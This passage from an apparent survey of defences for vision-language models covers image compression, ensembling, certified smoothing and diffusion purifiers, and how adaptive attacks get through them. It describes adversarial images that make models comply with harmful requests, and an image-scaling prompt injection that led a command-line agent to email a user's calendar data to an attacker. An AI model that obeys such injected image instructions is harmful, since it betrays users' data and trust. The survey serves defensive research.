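Reducing the image size by 10% almost eliminated the attack on Qwen-VL but hardly affected the one on LLaVA. Even after compression at quality 50, which visibly degrades the photograph, LLaVA refused about eight times as often as the 2.8% measured with an unperturbed image. The cause of the difference is unclear because the models, goals and optimisation methods all differ. Still, an operator cannot assume that a setting that stopped one attack will stop another. The noise results fit the linear argument, since weak noise had no effect on the Qwen-VL attack and only noise of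 about 13/255 disrupted it. Small colour shifts had erratic effects. The attack still succeeded 85% of the time after an upward shift of 10%, but only 16% of the time after a downward shift of the same size.

Success rates can mislead when the model also complies with harmful requests when the image is clean. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that JPEG compression at quality 90 "effectively neutralized" an attack that makes InstructBLIP, another LVLM, continue toxic text. On one set of harmful requests, compression lowered the success rate from 77.9% to 60.8%. InstructBLIP complied with 62.1% of these requests when the image was clean, so compression removed the whole effect of the attack. On a second set, HarmBench, compression lowered the success rate from 73.7% to 66.7%, but the clean rate was 56.3%, so about 10 of the 17 percentage points added by the attack remained.

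Simple alterations are meant to disrupt fine-grained changes, but an attacker can make other kinds. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses an image generator to make changes with no fixed limit on how much the pixels change, and tests them on OpenVLA and π0-FAST, models that control robots from camera images. Even at the extreme setting of JPEG quality 10, OpenVLA failed in 90% of trials and π0-FAST in 100%, compared with 23% and 14% without an attack. Reduced colour depth and added noise left the failure rate at 98% or more.

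### When the attacker includes the alteration

In all of these tests, the operator altered the image after the attacker had finished optimising. An attacker who expects a resize can include it in the optimisation. Resizing and blurring are weighted sums of pixel values, so the attacker can compute exact gradients through them, and can replace JPEG's rounding with the smooth approximation described in the previous section.

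In the linear example, an attacker who does not know that the operator averages two-by-two blocks keeps 25% of the original effect. An attacker who knows this moves all four values in a block in the same direction, chosen to raise the score after averaging, and keeps 37.5% on average. Against this attacker, the defence still reduces a budget of 4/255 to the equivalent of 1.5/255, but CLIP without a defence fails almost completely even at 1/255. The operator could average over larger blocks, but this would make the picture blurrier. The attacker can respond with smooth perturbations, which compression and blurring largely preserve. *PrivMark* names this as one of two standard ways to harden a perturbation, along with optimising over random alterations.

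Randomising the alteration slows the attack, but attackers can overcome it with expectation over transformation (EOT). *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tests a defence that resizes the image at random to between 299 and 331 pixels and places it on a black canvas. EOT had already broken this defence, known as random resizing and padding, on an image classifier.

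The clearest measurement on CLIP comes from *ATAC*, which uses one flipped and four rotated copies of the image to correct the embedding. Averaged over six datasets, this defence kept 76.7% accuracy against ordinary PGD at 4/255. *ATAC* also tested an attack that optimised over the flips, rotations and correction together, which reduced accuracy to 7.2%.

Preprocessing can also create a weakness. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes large images that look harmless at full size but display written instructions once a system shrinks them. Bicubic downscaling, a common method, computes each new pixel from a four-by-four neighbourhood and gives some of those 16 pixels much more weight than others. The attacker changes the heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of the picture so that the hidden text appears after shrinking. The company first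 had to identify each product's scaling method by sending test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. The attack then worked against Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio and others. In Google's Gemini command-line tool, one such image caused the model to email a user's calendar data to the attacker, because the configuration approved tool calls automatically. Trail of Bits advises developers to limit upload dimensions instead of downscaling, to show users the exact image that the model receives, and to require confirmation before sensitive actions. An operator who adds resizing as a defence should at least check that it does not enable this attack.

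### Averaging and voting over altered copies

One altered copy may lose detail that another keeps, so several defences combine many copies. Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) classifies each copy and averages the predictions. In *ATAC*'s comparison, TTE used nine alterations: a horizontal flip, four crops, and the same crops flipped. Ten steps of PGD at 4/255 reduced a mid-sized CLIP model's average accuracy over 13 datasets from 62.6% to 0.1%. TTE raised this to 8.6%, and accuracy on clean images was 63.0% with TTE. Some detectors also compare altered copies, and flag the image if the answers disagree.

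Results varied widely around the average. TTE reached 32.6% on STL10, a set of everyday objects, and 30.2% on Caltech101, but 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on satellite images. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points on STL10. These figures are for an attacker who ignored the defence. A likely reason for the weak result is that PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, pushing the image so far into the wrong class that a flip or a crop does not bring it back.

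Voting improves accuracy if the model is usually right on each copy and reduces it if the model is usually wrong. If nine copies were independent and each gave the right answer with probability 0.6, the majority would be right 73% of the time, but with a probability of 0.4 it would be right only 27% of the time. Copies of an attacked image all contain versions of the same perturbation, so they are far from independent, and the real benefit is smaller. Each copy also needs its own pass through the model, so the computation grows with the number of copies.

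An LVLM's answers are sentences, which cannot be averaged like class scores. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, propose SmoothVLM, which votes on a yes-or-no question about each answer instead:

1. Make N copies of the image and set a random 5% to 20% of the pixels in each to zero.
2. Generate a response to every copy.
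3. Ask another language model whether each response achieves the attacker's goal.
4. Take the majority verdict and return a random response that agrees with it.

SmoothVLM is designed to stop adversarial patches, where the attacker can change a small region of the image in any way. With ten copies of the image, it reduced attack success to 5% or less on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The judge in these experiments compared each response with the attacker's target. An operator would not know that target, so a deployed version would need a more general test for harmful or hijacked output.

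The paper also gives a formula for the probability that the defence works:

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

α is the probability that the attack fails on a single masked copy. If α is 0.8, using ten copies raises the probability that the defence succeeds to 99.4%. But the value of α depends on the assumption that masking enough of a patch's pixels usually disables it. Sun and colleagues observed this for the patches they tested, though they cannot rule out a patch that survives masking. They searched for one using EOT over 8,000 iterations, and the attack's success rate stayed very low. They attribute this partly to the amount of computation the search requires, which an attacker with more resources could supply. They also acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to perturbations spread across the whole image. Masking 20% of the pixels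 leaves 80% of such a perturbation in place.

### Randomised smoothing

With one particular choice of alteration, independent Gaussian noise on every pixel value, voting gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about the attack. Let f be any classifier. Randomised smoothing defines a new classifier g, which returns the class that f would choose most often if someone added noise to the image again and again:

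g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + z) = c), where z ~ N(0, σ²I)

Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. If an attacker shifts the image by a perturbation of L2 length r, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by r as well. When r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and no function f, however strange, can treat them very differently. At worst, the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The answer cannot change until these two are equal, which gives the certified radius:

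R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

For example, suppose σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, R is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.32 can change g's answer, regardless of what the attacker knows or how long they search.

That radius of 0.32 is small compared with the attacks in this field. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1, which is 19 times as long. Within a radius of 0.32, an attacker could change every value by only a fifth of one step on the 255-step scale, or about 417 values by 4/255 each. To certify a radius of 6.1 at the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 4.7 on pixel values that range from 0 to 1, which would leave no picture visible. Measuring the perturbation with another norm does not avoid the problem. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues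 (2023) note in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* that certificates for norms other than L2 shrink with the square root of the number of pixel values and become too small to be useful.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the standard algorithm, CERTIFY, estimates it by sampling. As Nirala and colleagues set it out:

1. Classify n₀ noisy copies of the image and pick the most frequent class as the candidate.
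2. Classify n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with confidence 1 − α, often 99.9%.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound as p_A and 1 − p_A as p_B. Otherwise, abstain.

The second batch is needed because a class may win the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then overestimate its probability. The guarantee can still fail if the samples are unrepresentative, with probability at most α. It also covers only whether the answer changes, so a stable answer may still be wrong.

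The number of copies limits the certified radius even when the model assigns every copy to the same class. In that case, the lower bound on p_A is α raised to the power 1/n. At 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is then 1.50σ with 100 copies, 2.46σ with 1,000 and 3.20σ with 10,000, and each step takes about ten times as much computation.

CLIP is harder to certify because users can change its classes at any time by writing new sentences, and every change creates a new classifier to certify. The image embeddings do not depend on the sentences, so Nirala and colleagues store the embeddings of all the noisy copies and recompute only their comparisons with the sentences. This was 46 times as fast on ImageNet, but storing 100,000 embeddings of 512 numbers takes about 200 megabytes for a single image. A faster version replaces the stored embeddings with a fitted normal distribution, but its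 radii are estimates with no guarantee.

### Certified results for CLIP-style models

Certified accuracy at radius R is the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least R. It depends on how accurately the model classifies noisy images, and CLIP-style models were trained with little noise. *PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, leaves the networks unchanged and replaces the fixed words around each class name in the text prompt with learned vectors. The few-shot version trains these vectors to classify 16 noisy examples per class correctly. The zero-shot version adjusts them for each test image so that predictions over 100 noisy copies become more confident and more consistent. Xia and colleagues instead put a small denoising network before the encoder and a correction network after it.

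The table gives certified accuracy in percent. PLIP is a CLIP-style model for microscope images of tissue, and SigLIP 2 is a newer model related to CLIP. Xia and colleagues classified images from 50 ImageNet classes with a small trained layer on top of the encoder. Their retrieval test measured whether the model picked the right caption for a photograph.

| Model and task | Added to smoothing | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | Source |
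|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP, 9 tissue classes | nothing | 38.2 | 20.8 | 11.0 | Hussein and colleagues |
| PLIP, 9 tissue classes | few-shot prompts | 67.6 | 52.2 | 26.4 | Hussein and colleagues |
| PLIP, 9 tissue classes | few-shot and per-image prompts | 81.0 | 74.8 | 48.4 | Hussein and colleagues |
| CLIP, 50 ImageNet classes | denoiser and correction | 79.0 | 72.6 | 50.0 | Xia and colleagues |
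| SigLIP 2, 50 ImageNet classes | denoiser and correction | 85.6 | 81.3 | 64.0 | Xia and colleagues |
| CLIP, COCO captions | denoiser and correction | 10.8 | 9.3 | – | Xia and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2, COCO captions | denoiser and correction | 20.6 | 16.0 | – | Xia and colleagues |

The certificates in the row with the highest PLIP figures hold for the prompts learned from the clean image, but do not bound what an attacker can do to the whole procedure. The theorem assumes that f stays the same function when the image changes. If the defence learns new prompts from every test image, an attacked image produces different prompts and therefore a different f. The few-shot prompts avoid this problem because they stay fixed.

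A prediction can also be certified as robust and still be useless. Plain PLIP scores 11.0% both at a radius of 1.0 and on clean images at the same noise level, about what a model would get by always choosing the same one of the nine classes. On chest X-rays, the full PromptSmooth method certified 52.6% at a radius of 0.75 with two classes and 32.0% with three, both close to chance.

The gap between ImageNet and COCO arises because the candidate answers are much closer together in COCO. The 50 ImageNet classes are far apart in the embedding space, but many of COCO's thousands of captions are nearly synonymous, so a slight turn of the image vector changes which caption ranks first. CLIP picked the right caption for 56.1% of clean images, and this fell to 10.8% at a radius of 0.25. Open-ended use of a VLM resembles the caption test more than the 50-class one. *Semantic Robustness Certification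 for Vision-Language Models* certifies predictions against changes in an object's shape, size or style rather than against pixel perturbations.

### Certifying a model that writes text

Smoothing relies on a majority vote across noisy copies of an image, but free-form answers rarely produce a majority. An LVLM asked about the same noisy photograph twice may write "a dog runs on the grass" and then "a dog is running across a lawn". If each distinct string counts as a class, almost every copy votes for a different one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ answers of 20 tokens. Two approaches avoid this problem, one by certifying an earlier stage of the model and the other by reducing the text to a few categories.

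Xia and colleagues certify the image encoder. They average its output vectors over noisy copies and prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the attacked and the clean embedding:

cos ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1, with S = (1 + average cosine under noise) / 2

If noise with σ = 0.25 leaves an average cosine of 0.9, then S is 0.95, and a perturbation of length 0.25 cannot push the similarity below 0.48. The paper's threshold for protection is 0.5. With the added networks, CLIP reached an average certified radius of 0.27 at this noise level.

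A similarity of 0.5 does not guarantee that the language model writes the right answer. In the same paper, LLaVA-1.5 with TeCoA, an adversarially trained encoder, kept an average similarity of 0.61 under one attack but produced acceptable captions for only 17% of the images.

Xia and colleagues also attacked the smoothed LLaVA-1.5 at 16/255, using eight noisy copies per image. The share of acceptable captions rose from between 1% and 3% without the defence to between 63% and 71% with it, and remained at 92% on clean images. The certificate does not cover this gain, because a change of 16/255 can have an L2 length of 24. The three attacks were designed to make the model describe a second picture chosen by the attacker. The attacker had access to the encoder and the added networks, but it is easier to make a caption wrong than to make it describe a particular picture.

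Their own measurements on CLIP suggest that such an attack could do more damage. With an L2 budget of 8, which is about 5/255 per value if spread evenly, the attack pushed the similarity between embeddings below 0.5 for almost 95% of images. Yet classification accuracy stayed between 86% and 87% for every budget from 0.5 to 16, and the lack of a drop over a 32-fold increase is a warning sign. The accuracy figures probably overstate the model's robustness, because the attack minimised embedding similarity and never targeted the class.

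*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. A judge, in practice another language model, sorts each response into a category, and the vote is over categories. For content moderation, the categories are harmful and harmless. For a robot, they are the commands it can execute. For general questions, the judge compares each new answer with the earlier ones and groups it with the first that means the same, or starts a new group if none does. Whether two answers mean the same is not always clear-cut, so these groups can depend on the order in which the answers arrive. Only content moderation and robot commands give clearly defined categories.

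The paper allows for mistakes by the judge. If the judge errs at rate e and the measured share of harmless responses is at least q, the true share is at least (q − e)/(1 − 2e). For any e below 0.5 and q above 0.5, this is no lower than q, so ignoring the errors is safe. However, the proof assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions. Suppose that 60% of the responses are harmful and the judge labels a third of those harmless, but never makes the opposite mistake. It then labels 60% of all responses harmless, and the system certifies a "harmless" verdict even though most of the model's responses are harmful. This kind of error is plausible because attackers look for harmful responses that a judge will label harmless.

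Seferis and colleagues tested harmful requests on LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5. Their certificate covers only the verdict that most responses are harmless, so the wording of any single response can still change. For one of the requests they examined closely, the model mostly complied even without an attack on the image, so there was no harmless verdict to certify. The average radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000, which matches the calculation for unanimous votes. On four A100 GPUs, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38, against about 1.6 seconds for a single response.

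This method suits refusals unusually well because the harmful request is in the text, which the noise does not change, so the model can refuse without making out the picture. A question about a road sign or a blood-test result depends on details that noise at σ = 0.5 would hide. Even for refusals, the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify at this noise level is 1.6, about a fifteenth of the maximum length of a 16/255 perturbation.

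## Removing the perturbation with a generative model

Compression and blurring remove fine detail without replacing it. A generative model can add plausible detail, because it has learned from many photographs what fine detail usually looks like. A purifier of this kind adds noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to reconstruct the image before the VLM processes it. The first such purifiers, listed in *DiffAttack* (2023), used generative adversarial networks and other older generators. Since 2022, most have used diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

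### Adding noise and taking it away again

Developers train a diffusion model by mixing photographs with varying amounts of Gaussian noise and teaching a network to estimate the noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start from the suspicious image instead. Their defence, DiffPure, works in two stages:

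1. Choose a time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise), and mix the image x with random noise z.
2. Run the denoiser from t* back to 0 in small steps, and pass the result to the model.

The first stage takes a single calculation:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · z, where z ~ N(0, I) and α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

Here β sets how fast the noise grows. With a common schedule, in which β rises from 0.1 to 20, α is about 0.90 at t* = 0.1. The image keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models normally use. Relative to the image, the noise is about 43/255 on the ordinary scale, or about five times the size of a perturbation of 8/255.

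The denoiser removes the perturbation by estimating which clean photograph could have produced the noisy one and redrawing the fine detail. The noise itself does not cancel the perturbation, as the linear example showed. If the denoiser cannot distinguish the noisy version of a clean image from that of an attacked one, it returns nearly the same picture for both.

After DiffPure adds noise, a clean image and its perturbed copy look alike pixel by pixel, but not necessarily as a whole. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74, about ten times the noise's standard deviation of 0.17 (on pixel values from 0 to 1). A detector designed for that specific pattern could still find it reliably. DiffPure therefore works only if the denoiser removes the pattern, and an attacker who knows about DiffPure can search for patterns that survive denoising.

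With too little noise, the perturbation survives. With too much, the content disappears, and the denoiser may draw a plausible picture of something else. Nie and colleagues prove that noisy clean images and noisy attacked images become statistically more alike as t* grows. They also bound the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean one, with high probability:

‖x̂ − x_clean‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

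C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ, half the integral of β up to t*, grows with t*. The bound is never smaller than the perturbation δ, so it limits the distortion that purification can add but does not show that purification removes the perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. Robust accuracy was highest at a t* of 0.075 for L-infinity perturbations, 0.1 for L2 perturbations and 0.15 for an attack that moves pixels instead of recolouring them, so an operator who does not know which attack to expect has to choose a compromise value.

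DiffPure's published results were better than those of adversarial training. At t* = 0.1, it kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 classifier behind DiffPure scored 67.8% on clean images and 40.9% on attacked ones. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 37.9% on attacked images. Nie and colleagues tested robustness on only 512 images per dataset because the attacks took so much computation.

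### Letting the image set the noise level

DiffPure uses the same t* for every image. DiffCAP, which Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, chooses it separately for each one:

1. Compute the image's embedding with a small CLIP encoder.
2. Add a little noise, equal to 0.01 of the diffusion time, and compute the embedding again.
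3. Compare the two embeddings by cosine similarity. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and run the denoiser from that point back to 0.

A perturbation depends on a precise combination of pixel values, so the first additions of noise should change an attacked image's embedding sharply. Once adding more noise barely changes the embedding, the perturbation has presumably stopped working. To set the threshold τ, Fu and colleagues add noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarities in the two groups look like samples from one distribution, then take the mean similarity for the clean images. This gave a τ of 0.96, and values between 0.956 and 0.967 with five different CLIP encoders. In their captioning test, DiffCAP needed about a third as many diffusion steps as DiffPure.

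Fu and colleagues also prove that adding enough noise restores the right class, but the proof uses randomised smoothing and, even for perturbations of 2/255, can require far more noise than DiffCAP adds. Evidence that DiffCAP works therefore has to come from experiments.

The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B against an attacker who ignores the defence. Each cell shows three scores, for clean images and for perturbations of 2/255 and 4/255, in that order. COCO scores are CIDEr, and the others are percentages of correct answers. TextVQA contains questions about writing in photographs. JPEG-DL is a JPEG step with learned settings. The times are for the defence alone, mostly on an A100 GPU.

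| Defence | COCO captions | VQAv2 | TextVQA | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | – |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 / 106.4 / 77.2 | 68.8 / 60.8 / 45.8 | 34.6 / 27.2 / 21.1 | 0.01 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 / 108.4 / 105.0 | 67.3 / 65.8 / 66.0 | 20.9 / 22.0 / 22.2 | 2.3 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 / 119.6 / 116.9 | 70.3 / 69.1 / 68.5 | 28.3 / 29.0 / 28.9 | 1.1 |

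Both diffusion purifiers remove almost all of the attack's effect, and the remaining loss also appears when they process clean images. This loss is small for captioning and large for reading text in images. On TextVQA, DiffPure lowers LLaVA's score of 37 by 16 points, and DiffCAP lowers it by nearly 9. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the JPEG step comes within two points of DiffCAP on TextVQA in a hundredth of the time, but it quickly becomes less effective as the budget grows. At 16/255 it fails almost completely, with a COCO score of 5.0 compared with 109.7 for DiffCAP.

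DiffCAP also disrupted an attack meant to make MiniGPT-4 comply with harmful requests. The model complied with 24 of 40 requests when the image was attacked at 16/255, with 14 after DiffCAP had purified that image, and with 16 when the image was clean.

Fu and colleagues impose a minimum noise time of 0.04 when the attacker's budget is above 4/255, so the stopping rule does not set the right noise level entirely by itself. An operator cannot know the attacker's budget and would have to apply the minimum to every image.

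### Training the purifier on attacked images

DiffPure and DiffCAP use diffusion models trained without adversarial images. In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tune InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction, on pairs of attacked and clean images. The instruction is to remove the adversarial noise while preserving the original details. The model learns to reconstruct the clean image using the attacked one as a guide.

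CoDefend also changes the prompt. For each training question, a gradient-guided search replaces words in a short prefix until BLIP and BLIP-2, two open VLMs, are most likely to answer correctly about the purified image. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tune a language model, LLaMA-2 7B, on the resulting examples. At inference, the fine-tuned model writes a prefix for the user's question, and the VLM receives the prefix, the question and the purified image. The operator doesn't need access to the VLM's weights.

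The hardest test trained the purifier on one attack, BARD, and used others for evaluation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and attack | No defence | DiffPure | CoDefend, image only | CoDefend with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VLATTACK | 50.4 | 44.5 | 58.8 | 50.4 |
| BLIP, BSA | 61.8 | 50.4 | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| BLIP, TRANSFER | 53.5 | 74.8 | 89.0 | 82.7 |
| BLIP-2, TRANSFER | 37.1 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 41.1 |
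| MiniGPT-4, TRANSFER | 66.9 | 76.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 |

Training the purifier seems worthwhile, since it beat DiffPure in four of the five cases. The prefix is harder to justify because on BLIP it lowered accuracy under all three unfamiliar attacks, and under VLATTACK it cancelled the gain from purification. It did better when the test attack was also in the training data, but those tests were tiny. For BLIP-2 under BARD, the prefix raised accuracy from 62.5% to 65.6%. These percentages fit a test set of 32 questions, in which case the gain would be one question.

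On clean images, CoDefend lowered LLaVA-1.5's captioning score by 4%, compared with 16.5% for DiffPure. The score measures similarity between CLIP embeddings. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a noticeable delay at inference but don't report the time per image.

### Adding noise without a generative model

F3, by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, never denoises anything. It adds a second perturbation to counteract the first, and its output looks noisier than its input. The method uses cross-modal attention, the weights that the language model gives to each image token when it generates the first word of its answer. An attack distorts these weights. Zhang and colleagues noticed that random noise moves them back towards the clean pattern, even though the answer usually stays wrong. F3 therefore uses the noisy image only as a guide:

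1. Add random noise of up to 16/255 to the incoming image x, giving x_R.
2. Run the VLM on both images with the user's question, and record the attention weights A(x) and A(x_R).
3. Compute the gradient g of the distance ‖A(x) − A(x_R)‖ with respect to the pixels of x.
4. Move each pixel value against the sign of g by up to a limit such as 32/255, with the size of the step depending on the gradient.

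On 1,000 VQAv2 questions, an attack reduced InstructBLIP's score from 76.0 to 24.9, and F3 raised it to 54.7. Random noise of the same maximum size raised it only to 31.3, so the direction of the added noise matters. F3 also lowered the score on clean images from 76.0 to 63.3. On a set of questions about ImageNet photographs, F3 scored 72.8% on clean images and 65.1% on attacked ones, while DiffPure scored 62.3% and 59.9%.

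F3 doesn't need a diffusion model or a fixed image size, so it should adapt more easily to charts, documents and high-resolution photographs. But it needs the VLM's gradients, so operators can't use it on models they can reach only through an API. The attacks in these tests were also weak. Undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B still scored 17.2% on VQAv2 under AutoAttack at 16/255, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues had reduced the same model to 2.9% at only 2/255.

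### Time and resolution

Denoising takes most of the time, and it takes longer with more steps. Nie and colleagues use steps of 0.001, so an ImageNet image at t* = 0.15 needs 150 passes through a large network. On InstructBLIP-7B, Zhang and colleagues found that inference with DiffPure took 48 to 58 times as long as normal, depending on the GPU. Inference with F3 took about four times as long as normal.

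Purification may work with fewer denoising steps. *ADBM* (2024) reports that using fewer steps with DDIM, a sampler that adds no new randomness during denoising, slightly lowered clean accuracy but had no significant effect on robustness. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, compared two versions of Divide-and-Conquer, a purifier that adds extra noise where the model's attention is strongest. On an image of a web page, the 200-step version took 45.6 seconds on an H100 GPU and the four-step version took 1.05 seconds, with similar accuracy.

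Each run of a purifier draws new noise and may lead to a different answer, so an operator can run it several times and take a vote. On TextVQA, the four-step version lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's clean accuracy by 4 points with a vote over 20 runs, and by 10.8 points when Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of individual runs. At 1.41 seconds each, 20 runs in sequence take 28 seconds.

Resolution affects text even more. Many diffusion models accept only images of 256 by 256 pixels, and purifiers usually shrink the input to fit. This raised the TextVQA loss from 4 points to 35.7. Lin and colleagues avoid shrinking the image by cutting it into overlapping tiles, purifying each at full resolution and blending the results. Resizing may therefore contribute as much as noise to DiffPure's poor text scores.

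### Attacks through the purifier

None of the VLM results so far involve an attacker who optimises through the purifier. *DiffAttack* attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers to unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness, which affect the published figures.

Approximate gradients are the best-documented problem. With the same classifier, budget and t*, Nie and colleagues report 81.4% robust accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA with averaging over random draws, and 70.6% under AutoAttack. For AutoAttack they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. This needs little memory but is accurate only while the numerical errors stay small. *ADBM* instead uses gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest. This takes more computation but gives the attacker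 the full gradient. As described earlier, using exact gradients more than halved the measured robustness of score-based purification, a close relative of DiffPure.

DiffPure's use of random noise also casts doubt on its reported robustness. When Nie and colleagues used a denoising process without random noise, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They attribute the drop to losing the protection of randomness. It could also mean that their attack, which averaged over 20 draws, did not account for the randomness well enough, although they chose 20 because more draws no longer lowered accuracy. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with EOT did more damage to diffusion purifiers than AutoAttack, leaving GDMP, a variant of DiffPure that guides the denoising, with only 24% robust accuracy. DiffPure's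 70.6% was measured with AutoAttack, so a stronger attack would probably reduce it considerably.

A purifier's measured accuracy also depends on how its runs are scored. Suppose a purifier fails on an attacked image in 30% of runs. Scoring one run per image gives 70% accuracy, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator instead takes a majority vote over nine runs, the answer is right 90% of the time. Because a single-run score describes neither situation, *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) evaluates purifiers under a majority vote, and Lin and colleagues do the same.

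The table shows how VLM purifiers scored when researchers attacked them with knowledge of the defence. The COCO score is CIDEr, and the others are percentages. "Fixed noise" is DiffPure's method with t* = 0.2 and two denoising steps. Divide-and-Conquer is the four-step version, and its stronger setting adds more noise outside the high-attention region.

| Purifier | Test and budget | Gradient through the purifier | Attacker ignores it | Attacker knows it | Source |
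|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCAP | LLaVA-1.5, COCO, 8/255 | identity approximation | 123.4 | 114.9 | Fu and colleagues |
| F3 | LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQAv2, 8/255 | not specified | – | 60.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DiffCAP | Qwen3-VL, shopping, 64/255 | exact | 25.0 | 10.0 | Lin and colleagues |
| Fixed noise | Qwen3-VL, shopping, 64/255 | exact | 85.0 | 50.8 | Lin and colleagues |
| Divide-and-Conquer | Qwen3-VL, shopping, 64/255 | exact | 87.5 | 57.5 | Lin and colleagues |
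| The same, stronger noise | Qwen3-VL, shopping, 64/255 | exact | 89.2 | 80.8 | Lin and colleagues |

The table omits CoDefend because Zhu and colleagues report no attack optimised through their purifier. Their results therefore give little indication of how well CoDefend would work against an attacker who has a copy of the purifier.

Fu and colleagues attacked DiffCAP on 100 images per dataset, with 50 iterations and three random draws per gradient. But they computed gradients as if the entire purifier were the identity function, the same shortcut that had made score-based purification look more robust than it was. In four of their eight comparisons, averaging over draws made the attack less effective, which suggests that the search was far from finding the worst-case perturbation.

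Zhang and colleagues shortened AutoAttack to 20 steps and 10 draws, a tenth of the usual computation. Against this version, F3 kept 60.2% with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 50.9% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. F3's output depends on the sign of a gradient, which blocks an attacker's gradients just as JPEG rounding does. The paper describes no smooth substitute for the sign, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a better adaptive attack is possible.

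Lin and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests. Qwen3-VL-8B chose one of five products on a simulated shopping page, and the attacker could perturb the photo of one wrong product. The perturbation budget of 64/255 made the change visible, but two annotators recognised the products at least as well as in clean photos. The attack differentiated exactly through every denoising step and averaged over two noise draws per iteration.

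DiffCAP did badly even when the attack did not account for it. It stops once the embedding settles, and other stopping thresholds and encoders raised its accuracy to at most 35%. A fixed noise level worked far better on these pages. SSNI, another purifier that estimates the noise level from the image, failed in a similar way because its estimator did not distinguish strong, smooth perturbations from ordinary content. DiffCAP's near-perfect recovery at 2/255 and 4/255 evidently does not extend to such attacks, although the 20 pages in its adaptive test are too few for a precise estimate.

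The informed attacker reduced accuracy by 30 to 34 points with fixed noise and Divide-and-Conquer, but both still did much better than JPEG compression, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. With the stronger noise setting, the attack reduced accuracy by only 8 points, but the defence lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. All of these accuracies under attack are upper bounds. When Lin and colleagues tripled the number of iterations and added a restart in a test on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 15 points with fixed noise and 2.5 points with Divide-and-Conquer.

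Faster purifiers also make this kind of attack more practical. Zhang and colleagues put the time for an adaptive AutoAttack through DiffPure on InstructBLIP at 25 hours on an H800 GPU. When a purifier uses two or four denoising steps, both evaluators and attackers can compute exact gradients on an ordinary research budget.

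## Correcting CLIP's input or embedding at inference

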